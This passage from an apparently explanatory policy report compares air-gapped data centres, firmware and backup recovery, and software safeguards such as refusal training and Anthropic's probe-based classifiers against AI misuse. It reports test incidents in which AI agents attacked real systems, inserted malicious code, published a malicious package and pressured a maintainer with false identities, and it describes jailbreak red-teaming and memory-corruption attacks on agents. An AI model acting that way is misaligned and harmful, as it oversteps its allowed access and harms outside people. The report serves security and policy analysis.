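The design divides the facility into strictly separate partitions and uses data diodes to control the direction of traffic. Formally verified protocols govern what crosses between partitions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, whereas testing can miss flaws. It is laborious for large programs, which is one reason the design keeps features to a minimum. A protocol that can carry only a question in and an answer out is far easier to prove correct than a general-purpose network.

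In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, an earlier presentation, Comer and Young (2026) arrived at such a design by starting with the losses they wanted to prevent, listing the steps a data centre must perform, and removing everything unnecessary. Their facility runs intermittently, tolerates delays, has fixed software and no networking, restricts what anyone can bring in, and keeps very few people on site. They compare it to a factory. They also conclude that the usual approach, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, has "limited upside".

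RAND says that such data centres "can be built today with proven technologies". That seems plausible for the separate parts, since diodes and formal verification both have a long history. But RAND also recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim is about technical feasibility and does not mean that a working facility exists. The claim is more optimistic than the SL5 draft, which leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. Part of the difference may be scope, because chips that run fixed software in a nearly empty building face fewer kinds of attack than chips in a research laboratory.

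RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A model in one could analyse a batch of intelligence reports overnight, but it could not browse the web or work through a company's online accounts, as many commercial agents now do. Emergency response is a slightly surprising choice if the service is as intermittent as Comer and Young proposed, because emergencies usually need a quick response.

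Some organisations instead want an air gap to protect their own data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped models for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure mainly for this reason, and cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. An air gap can keep an organisation's questions away from an AI provider, but if the organisation holds its own copy of the model, the air gap also prevents the provider from monitoring that copy.

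### NIST's draft for ordinary data centres

NIST's draft starts from the connected data centres that most companies use. Guo and Tomlinson compare these with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, for which NIST already has security guidelines. They find that the access zone of an AI data centre has to handle much more than a supercomputer's. NIST's draft aims to manage the connection to the outside, while the SL5 draft tries to remove it.

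NIST's draft includes air gaps as an occasional measure. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, quotes the draft's advice on protecting sensitive training data, which lists encryption, access controls, monitoring of model inputs and outputs, and "sometimes physical air-gapping".

| | SL5 draft | RAND's design | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Developing and running models inside a company | Running finished models | Training and running models in general |
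| Connection to outside | None for the network as a whole; a cap on data leaving the weight enclaves | Limited, through one-way links | An access zone, with an air gap in some cases |
| Software | Only signed code runs near the weights | Fixed | A broad range of AI software |
| Building and staff | Detailed rules | Restricted access | Outside its scope |
| Stage | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Design, August 2026 | Public draft, July 2026 |

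NIST plans to cover buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff separately. Until it does, a company could follow the draft and still leave its server room unlocked. The draft is a threat analysis on which NIST plans to base later guidelines, and it was open for comment until 25 September 2026. The two efforts are in contact. The agenda of a workshop on AI data-centre security (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Lisa Thiergart on the SL5 standard and another on a RAND standard for level 3.

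### A test with the internet switched on

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. The test was not air-gapped, because AISI had given the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

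In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

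The agents used a connection that AISI had deliberately left open, and the institute stresses that they did not escape from their test environment. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough as models improved. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on the morning of 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. In a theft, a similar delay of about three days would allow about 32 gigabytes to leave at 1 megabit per second. That is 3% of the trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight, but a quarter of the one-bit copy.

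AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the organisation was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. This setup is a filtered connection rather than an air gap. An air gap would have protected outsiders better, but it would have made the tests less realistic by limiting the agents to tools that staff had copied in beforehand. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

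A test environment believed to be isolated may also still be connected to the internet. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found the fourth incident only after discovering that its first search of its records for tests that might have been online was incomplete. The company believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

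These cases are a reason to prefer physical isolation to a software setting, because a setting can be wrong for months without anyone noticing, while an inspector can see whether a cable is there. None of the incidents involved a malicious user, but anyone who wanted to direct an agent at outside targets would need the same kind of connection.

### Which routes an air gap closes

An air gap is strongest against theft over a network (route 2). A remote attacker cannot log in, send commands or receive a copy of the weights. The attacker has to recruit an insider, enter the building or tamper with something that staff will carry in, all of which are slower and riskier than working from another country.

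Tampering with supplies is the most likely of these for a state to attempt. The SL5 draft calls for testing chips before a company accepts them, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage buying their components from China. Malicious code introduced this way could still sabotage work behind an air gap, although sending data out would be difficult. Removing the code requires a clean copy of the system.

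An air gap gives much less protection against harmful requests (route 1). A public chatbot cannot be air-gapped, so the most dangerous model could be in a sealed building while millions of people used a slightly weaker one over the internet. An authorised user inside the building can still ask for help with a weapon. The answer might be only a few kilobytes long, which would pass through any practical cap in less than a second and be short enough to remember or write down.

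An insider (route 5) can misuse the model more easily than steal its weights, because using the model is part of the job, while theft means getting past obstacles such as the two-person rule, clearances and searches at the door. Isolation may make misuse harder to notice if it excludes the outside auditors and monitoring services that watch a connected system. The operator has to keep its own records of requests and have somebody independent read them.

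Open-weight models (route 3) are already outside any boundary. Isolation also doesn't affect a barred group with smuggled chips (route 4), which could itself use an air gap to hide from location checks. Isolation therefore mainly helps prevent the theft of dangerous closed models. This matters a lot because no later control can recall a stolen copy, but it covers only one of the five routes well.

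### What isolation costs

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the full cost of building or running an SL5 data centre. Neither the SL5 draft nor RAND's summary of its design gives a price.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers how to stop a data centre from leaking data by unintended physical routes, such as radio signals. It proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers. This is one of the few figures available, and it covers a small part of the problem. It comes from a three-week research project, excludes the cost of guards, and assumes that a leak of a few kilobits per second is acceptable. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a trillion-weight model compressed to one bit per weight would take six years, so the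 assumption is reasonable for weights, though not for passwords or encryption keys.

Keeping two people with the highest clearance in a building day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. Their pay would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on chips. Finding people who can pass the vetting and are willing to accept close monitoring may be harder than paying them.

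Lost time probably costs more than either. Researchers have to wait for tests and signatures before their code can run near the weights, and a repair may have to wait for an escort. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres that train frontier models as an unprecedented concentration of value, which makes idle hours expensive. If a cluster has 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each and stay useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $200,000. Side-channel defences at 1% of the chips' price would cost $3 million, about as much as 15 idle days over the four years.

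No published study seems to have measured how much an air gap slows AI research. The evidence is mostly opinion. For example, OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* reports the view of a panel on AI in classified work that complete air-gapping preserves security but "stalls the mission". The size of the delay may determine whether companies adopt SL5, since a company that isolates its researchers could fall behind rivals that don't. A trial could measure the delay fairly cheaply by having two similar teams do the same work for a few months, one inside an air gap and one outside.

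## Systems that can be restored to a trusted state

Isolation makes a break-in harder, but some attacks will still succeed, and the damage then depends partly on how fast the victim can restore its systems from a clean copy. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) argue that because perfect protection is unattainable, systems should be designed to keep their critical functions running during an attack and recover efficiently afterwards.

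Restoring computers to a trusted state helps counter AI misuse in two ways. An AI company can restore machines that an intruder has hijacked, which ends the intruder's use of the company's chips and models. The victims of an AI-assisted attack, such as a hospital or a water company, can restore their own computers.

Restoring hijacked AI machines and restoring the systems that attackers target involve much the same techniques, but they help against different kinds of misuse. Cleaning a hijacked machine only works if its owner wants it clean, so it has no effect on a group that runs an altered open-weight model on its own chips. A hospital's backups work equally well whichever model the attacker used and whoever owned the chips, so they offer some protection even against open-weight models, which most hardware-level controls barely affect.

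### From intrusion to a clean machine

Deleting the attacker's program and restarting the server may not restore it to a trusted state, because malicious code can remain in firmware, which reinstalling the operating system does not replace. A server may have tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, including those in its GPUs, storage drives and network cards.

NIST's guide to repairing them is Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), also known as SP 800-193. The public draft, Regenscheid (2017), rests on three principles: protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them. It covers only firmware and the settings that firmware depends on, so a full restoration also needs ordinary security work. For an AI server, the steps would go roughly like this:

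1. **Detect the intrusion.** The server can check its firmware against trusted references when it starts. Other monitoring has to catch an attacker who changes only software or data.
2. **Isolate the machine.** Staff disconnect it so that the attacker cannot send more commands or reach other machines. They also save the logs and a copy of the attacked firmware, because later steps may overwrite the evidence.
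3. **Verify the firmware from a root of trust.** Software running under the operating system must not be able to interfere with this check. A device too simple to check itself can rely on another device in the server.
4. **Reload a signed image.** If the firmware fails the check, the device overwrites it with a backup image from separate storage, such as a second memory chip, after checking the signature. The operator then reinstalls the operating system and AI software, and compares a hash of the model's weights with one recorded earlier.
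5. **Recover the data.** This requires a copy that the attacker could not alter and that predates the intrusion.
6. **Replace the keys.** The attacker may have copied passwords, certificates and encryption keys. The operator should install new ones only once the machine is clean, or the attacker may copy those too.

Attestation can enforce the order of the last steps if the machine receives keys only after it passes, as in the model lease described earlier. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI on drones, medical sensors and other devices outside data centres.

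Regenscheid calls a platform "recoverable" only if every device it needs to work can detect corruption and recover from it. If a single essential controller is corrupted and has no clean backup, the whole server could stay out of service.

The firmware steps are close to ordinary commercial practice. *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, from the chipmaker Microchip, describes storing a backup image separately from the running firmware. The backup can be a limited version that does just enough to fetch a full update. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of a specification for secure firmware, also follows NIST's three principles.

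Reloading a large model could take days under the strictest networking limits described earlier, unless each group of chips kept its own clean copy of the weights. An air-gapped data centre would need local copies of everything, because it cannot download them after an attack.

### When a clean copy is not enough

A backup image can be genuine and still have the flaw that let the attacker in. Regenscheid warns that reinstalling it may start a cycle of attack and recovery. Firmware should therefore refuse unauthorised returns to older versions with known weaknesses. But operators sometimes need an older version because a new one does not work, so the device also needs a secure way to permit this. It could require somebody to press a button on the machine, which would prevent malware from authorising the change but would not stop a dishonest technician.

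Operators also have to choose between automatic and manual recovery. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many machines at once, and that speed may matter more if AI lets criminals attack hundreds of hospitals in the same week. Manual recovery gives an administrator time to collect evidence and choose the right version to restore.

Repairing a program while it is running causes less downtime than stopping the machine and loading a known image, but until such repairs are reliable, reloading is safer. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) points out that most "self-healing" systems only restart failed processes or move work to other machines. After an attack, a bad repair can be worse than a crash, for instance if it lets the attacker past a permission check. Ciocarlie and colleagues think AI agents could eventually make repairs quickly enough to stop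 an attack in progress.

An attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key can defeat the whole process by producing malicious firmware that passes every signature check. If devices can update their list of trusted keys, the manufacturer can replace the stolen one, but Regenscheid notes that an updatable list is easier to tamper with. The theft of a secret fused into an AI chip at manufacture is more serious, because nobody can change that secret. The manufacturer can withdraw the chip's certificate, after which the chip might still do ordinary work but could no longer prove that it was trustworthy.

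### Backups beyond the attacker's reach

Signatures suit firmware because it changes rarely and the manufacturer approves each version. They are less useful for data that changes constantly, such as patient records or the notes an AI agent keeps about its work. Restoring such data depends on a backup, and an attacker who can reach the backup can destroy it too.

An attacker cannot reach an offline backup, such as a disconnected drive in a locked room, over a network until someone plugs it in to make the next copy. An unalterable backup can stay connected, but its storage system does not allow a copy to be changed or deleted before a set date. This is more convenient, but the owner has to trust that the attacker cannot take over the storage system as well.

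In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how much the location of a backup matters. The agents they studied run on a user's own machine and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files, which they are allowed to update. An attacker who takes control of such an agent, for example through a malicious document, can make it corrupt those files. The corruption affects the agent's behaviour in later sessions, and reinstalling the firmware or the model would not remove it.

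The researchers made a backup, added one legitimate change, corrupted the agent's files and then tried to restore them. In some tests, they also tried to destroy the backup as part of the attack.

| Where the backup was stored | Attack on the files only | Attack on the files and the backup |
|---|---|---|
| In storage the agent could not change | Restored | Restored |
| Under the agent's own account | Restored | Lost |

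In eight further attacks of different kinds, protected storage restored the files exactly every time, and the restored system also passed a functional check. This was a small test on one simplified agent, and it assumes that the operating system is trustworthy. An intruder who has taken over a whole server may control the operating system too. In that case, a separate account on the same machine would offer little protection, and the backup would have to be offline or on separately controlled hardware.

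Restoration also erased the legitimate change made after each backup. The test always included exactly one such change, so it does not show how much an ordinary user would lose. To estimate that, Chen and colleagues counted how many of an agent's own files or groups of files it changed in each of 236 normal sessions. The average was 0.99 and the median was 1. The agent changed no more than 2 in nine sessions out of ten, and never more than 3. The average varied with the kind of work, from 0.15 for coding to 2.09 for operations work, which included changing the agent's own settings.

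An agent that runs ten sessions between backups might change the same memory file each time, so fewer than ten files may be at risk. Chen and colleagues therefore do not extend the figures to longer intervals. The number of files is also a poor measure of their value, because a single memory file could hold months of notes.

Somebody still has to decide when to restore and which copy to use, and recognising when to restore was harder than protecting the backup. One tool that looked for changed files caught 52 of 55 attacks but also raised an alarm in 32 of 60 normal sessions. A user who restored after every alarm would keep losing legitimate work. The two most selective methods raised only 3 false alarms in the same 60 sessions, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught at most 15.

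### How little AI security research covers recovery

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, published or disclosed by July 2026. It identifies 452 safeguards and sorts them by purpose.

| Purpose | Examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Checking inputs, restricting which tools an agent can use | 247 | 54.6% |
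| Detection | Scanning for malicious instructions | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limiting an agent's permissions | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correction | Cleaning memory, returning to earlier software | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Keeping logs, withdrawing permissions, responding to incidents | 2 | 0.4% |

The figure of 2 in 452 overstates the neglect of restoration, because the review counts cleaning up memory and returning to earlier software as correction rather than recovery. Correction and recovery together contain 16 safeguards, or 3.5% of the total. The boundaries between categories are also uncertain, since two people working independently agreed on a safeguard's purpose only 69% of the time. Even so, no plausible reclassification would make recovery safeguards nearly as common as preventive ones.

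The review counts what researchers wrote about, so it cannot show how many companies have working backups. A general guide to server backups or firmware repair would have qualified only if it dealt with AI agents, and the listed search terms do not include "backup" or "restore". The low count is good evidence that researchers have neglected recovery for AI agents. Older methods may not solve some of the problems there, such as separating an agent's genuine memories from planted ones.

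### How often to make a copy

More frequent backups reduce the work lost in a restoration, but each one costs something to make and check. If an intrusion is equally likely at any time, the last clean copy will on average be half an interval old when it begins. Everything recorded while the intruder goes unnoticed is suspect too:

hours of work lost = half the backup interval + hours before detection

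Suppose a hospital spends $100 on each offline copy, mostly on staff time. Re-entering an hour's lost records costs $2,000, and the hospital has to restore its systems once every two years. If it detects every intrusion immediately, its average costs are:

| Backup interval | Cost of copies per year | Work lost per restoration | Cost of lost work per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $876,000 | 30 minutes | $500 | $876,500 |
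| 6 hours | $146,000 | 3 hours | $3,000 | $149,000 |
| 1 day | $36,500 | 12 hours | $12,000 | $48,500 |
| 2 days | $18,250 | 1 day | $24,000 | $42,250 |
| 1 week | $5,200 | 3.5 days | $84,000 | $89,200 |

The cheapest interval, in hours, is

√(2 × cost of a copy ÷ (restorations per hour × cost of an hour's lost work))

which comes to about 42 hours here. A hospital might still choose daily copies, because losing an extra half-day of medication records could harm patients as well as cost money. If the storage system made unalterable copies automatically for $1 each, the best interval would fall to about 4 hours.

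Slow detection can matter more than the interval between copies. In the AISI test described earlier, about three days passed before anyone noticed the agents' activity. The same delay at the hospital would add 72 hours of suspect records to each restoration, at an average cost of $72,000 a year, however often the hospital made copies. The delay also affects how long the hospital must keep its copies. If it kept only the last 24 hourly copies, all would date from after the intrusion, whereas 24 daily copies would include about three weeks of clean ones.

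Downtime may cost even more. If every hour without computers costs the hospital $5,000, a week-long outage costs $840,000 and a one-day outage $120,000. With one restoration every two years, cutting the outage from a week to a day would save an average of $360,000 a year, compared with about $41,000 from changing from weekly to daily copies. Once the hospital has reasonable backups, it would probably gain more from practising restoration and keeping spare equipment than from making copies more often.

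The same reasoning applies to an AI company. Each idle day costs the cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier about $200,000. If the company had to discard three days of training after an unnoticed intrusion and spend another day reloading its machines, it would lose about $800,000, even if it had saved the model every hour.

### Recovery times and costs in real attacks

The best recent figures come from ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment for the key. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack in the previous year. Sophos sells security products, but an outside firm ran the survey. The results do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so they indicate the cost of recovery in general.

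About 16% of the organisations fully recovered in less than a day, 55% within a week and 83% within a month. Another 14% took one to three months, and 3% took longer. The mean cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, was $1.70 million, but the median was only $375,000, so a minority of very expensive attacks raised the mean. These costs include downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business.

National averages vary a lot from year to year. The mean rose from $1.91 million to $2.51 million in the United States (Sophos, *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026*, 2026) and fell from $2.58 million to $1.49 million in Britain (Sophos, *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026*, 2026). The survey also covered only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, which leaves out some of the largest losses. Elastio (2026), another security company, cites an estimate of £1.9 billion for the total economic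 impact of the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, several thousand times Sophos's median.

Among organisations whose data the attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it and 48% paid the ransom, so at least 14% did both. Organisations with backups sometimes still pay, perhaps because the backups are incomplete or take too long to restore. About 45% of healthcare organisations and 47% of energy companies and utilities paid.

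Sophos recommends regular tests and offline or unalterable backups, but its published results do not compare these with backups that attackers could reach, so they cannot show how many days or dollars an offline copy saves. In Sophos's 2025 survey, as cited by Elastio, 38% of the organisations that paid more than the attackers first demanded reported that their backups had failed or malfunctioned. This is the closest evidence on cost, and it suggests that victims without working backups are in a weaker position to bargain, though other differences between victims could explain the figure.

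When utilities and factories restore a system, the restored data must match the equipment in use. NIST warns that failed backups in industrial settings can lead to long production stoppages, financial losses and safety incidents. Its *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) therefore treats backups as part of managing every change to the equipment. If a water company replaced a pump but had only an old backup of its controller, restoring it could give the new pump the wrong settings. A recovery exercise could reveal the mismatch before the company had to restore the controller after an attack.

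### What restoration cannot undo

Fast restoration shortens an attack and can make it less profitable. An intruder who has hijacked AI chips to write malware loses them sooner, and a hospital that can rebuild its records has less reason to pay a ransom. The effect on criminals' income is hard to measure. The median ransom payment fell by 62% between Sophos's 2024 and 2026 surveys, but the share of victims using backups barely changed, from 68% to 66%. Wider use of backups therefore can't explain most of the fall.

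Restoring a system also does not protect information that has already left it. In the 2026 survey, criminals both encrypted and stole data in 16% of attacks, or about 29% of the attacks that involved encryption. These victims can restore every file and still face a threat to publish the stolen copies.

Stolen model weights present the same problem. Reloading a server removes the thief's access to that machine but does not delete the copy on the thief's own chips. A developer can watermark its model to prove ownership later, but Oesch and colleagues note that this does not prevent private use of a stolen model. Cleaning a hijacked AI service also cannot take back an answer it has already given, such as instructions for making a weapon.

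## Feasibility and cost compared with software-level controls

The value of a licence, a sealed chip or an air gap depends on what it adds to the software-level controls AI companies already use. Those software controls are cheap, and researchers have measured some of them quite well, but they have not yet done so for most hardware-level controls.

### Four ways to control a model in software

Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests by giving it many of them and adjusting its weights until it is likely to refuse. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But as Ma and Forzani point out, the model keeps its full capabilities, so a cleverly worded request may still bring them out.

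A classifier is a separate check on what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic starts with written rules about what to allow, for example that its model Claude should help with chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. It uses these rules to generate training examples for the classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the company's latest version, which works like this:

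1. While Claude writes an answer, it produces a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A simple program called a probe multiplies each activation by a learned factor and adds up the results:

   score = (factor 1 × activation 1) + (factor 2 × activation 2) + … + a constant

2. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one alarming word does not stop a harmless answer.
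3. If the average passes a threshold, a small language model examines the request and the answer together. This happens with about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two results, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the small model 45%. If the total is too high, it blocks the answer.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

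Identity checks apply before anyone sends a request. A provider can ask who owns and runs a customer's company and what it wants the computing for, much as a bank does, and can keep its riskiest features for customers it has vetted. Ansari describes a version for cloud companies that counts each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning as the total approaches a regulatory threshold, without looking at code or data. But a customer whom one provider turns away can go to another, or split the work among several. Reuel and colleagues list as open problems how to decide which users should have access to a dangerous capability and how to recognise when users ask for it.

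Providers monitor for patterns across many requests and accounts, some of which may seem innocent individually. They close an account when investigators conclude that it is part of a harmful campaign.

### Two influence campaigns

For more than two years, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it has closed. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October 2026 and covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

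Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The local people they hired wrote much of the centre's material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

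The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to small and medium-sized publications. ChatGPT helped them improve the articles, write to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

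No chip-level control would have caught either campaign, because both ran on OpenAI's own chips, which were doing their usual work. The content and pattern of the requests revealed the campaigns, and only somebody with access to the accounts could examine those requests.

The case also shows that monitoring can be slow and incomplete. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI identified dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the report. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. A ban also covers only one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a link between an operation that Anthropic had exposed and a group whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had closed the year before.

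### What classifiers cost and how often they fail

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Anthropic's first classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to computation and the latest adds about 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them. The testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure of the design if it extracted answers to more than five questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

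| Design | Added computation, compared with the earlier system | Serious failures per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, checking requests and answers separately | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

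Anthropic recommends the last design. Testers attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours. None of them got all eight answers at the required level of detail.

The new design had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, which is very little data for judging whether it is safer than the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the new design is cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is safer, although it is clearly not much less safe.

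Most of the drop in refusals did not come from the new design. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for its first classifiers, but the version of the earlier system in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The 0.05% also includes any refusals that were correct.

One request in 2,000 is still a low rate, though it would mean 8.5 million refusals a day on Cankaya's example fleet, which answers about 17 billion requests in that time. These classifiers cover only one family of weapons, and a provider that added nine more of the same kind for other topics might refuse up to 0.5% of requests.

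### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

Outside testers have judged software safeguards less favourably than Anthropic's own testers have. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that institute staff posing as attackers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

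The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get harmful biological answers from the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to get them from the later one, which required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

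AISI's results do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because AISI's report came out before Anthropic finished testing its latest design and the two groups set different standards for success. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in the third design in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort. The fourth design could fail in the same way.

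Seven hours is one working day for a specialist, which is enough to stop a casual user but not a state or a well-funded group. However, an attacker on a live service must also avoid detection. Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, so 30 hours would mean roughly 3,400 attempts. A customer who sent that many suspicious requests might well lose the account before succeeding.

Some attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the general kinds that had beaten the earlier classifiers, and the model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive worse advice, but the gap between the two results suggests that better attacks could reduce accuracy less.

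Protection is much weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

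A system of voluntary safeguards has a serious weakness, because a determined customer can look for the least protected model that is good enough for the job. The fact that the best company's safeguards hold for seven hours may therefore matter less than the fact that another company's fail in ten minutes.

### When the user holds the weights

Software-level controls on a hosted model work because users can reach the model only through the provider. With an open-weight model, the user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and choose not to run the classifiers. The developer cannot close an account or fix a weakness discovered later, because copies are already on other people's machines. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

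A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. AISI considers the early evidence promising, since a model trained this way may lack the harmful skill but keep useful ones. It is unclear how precisely this can be done. In biology, vaccine researchers need much of what a weapon-maker would want to know. Reuel and colleagues list building models that resist modification by their users as another open problem.

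A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifier and monitoring. This protects against misuse by that company's customers, but anyone who wants to avoid the restrictions can download the same weights.

AISI's report put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models. The lower figure comes from general benchmarks and the higher one from tests of how long a task a model can complete. The figures may differ partly because developers of open models tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks.

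The gap between closed and open-weight models limits what software safeguards can achieve. Even if a developer perfectly guards a dangerous capability in a closed model, an open-weight model may offer the same capability within a year. AISI still thinks strong safeguards on the leading models are worthwhile because they create what some call an "adaptation buffer". This gives software companies months to repair weaknesses and governments months to prepare, but it only helps if they use the time.

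Epoch AI ran a controlled test of the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on the Firefox web browser (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On its own, the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. It exploited weaknesses that Firefox's developers had already fixed, but the fixes had not yet reached users. Getting those fixes to users faster would have helped more in this case than any safeguard on the model.

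### Months for software, years for chips

A provider can close an account in minutes and retrain a classifier in weeks or months. The time experts needed to get past safeguards rose 40-fold between models released six months apart. When testers find a weakness in a hosted system, the provider can fix it for every user at once.

New chips take far longer. By the estimate that Ansari adopted, from Onni Aarne and colleagues, development takes 18 months to four years and wide use another four. For work that started in December 2026:

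| Stage | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| First chips with the mechanism | Mid-2028 | End of 2030 |
| Wide use | Mid-2032 | End of 2034 |

Getting chips with built-in governance controls into common use would take 66 to 96 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so a capability that appears in a closed model today could spread through several generations of open-weight models before the chips were common.

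Some hardware-level controls don't require waiting for new chips. Nvidia's location software and confidential computing run on chips that customers already own, and a firmware licence might take a year if Nvidia agreed to it. But these are also the easiest controls for a determined owner to defeat. An air gap needs no new chip either, although the strictest plans assume better chips.

### The chips already sold

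Four years for wide use may be too pessimistic, because the industry is growing so fast. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the total ever sold doubles every nine months too. Suppose that from a certain date every new chip carries a control. The chips sold before that date then hold

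share of all computing power = 1 ÷ 2^(months since that date ÷ 9)

After 18 months there have been two doublings, so the older chips hold a quarter of all computing power. After three years there have been four, and they hold a sixteenth, or about 6%.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That would leave older chips with 38% of the total, close to the 40% the formula gives. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips are also better suited to that work. Older chips would provide only 22% of that capacity after one year.

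The result depends on continued growth. Epoch AI notes that sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed once. The table shows what would happen if growth slowed again just as the new chips arrived, assuming nobody retires an old chip.

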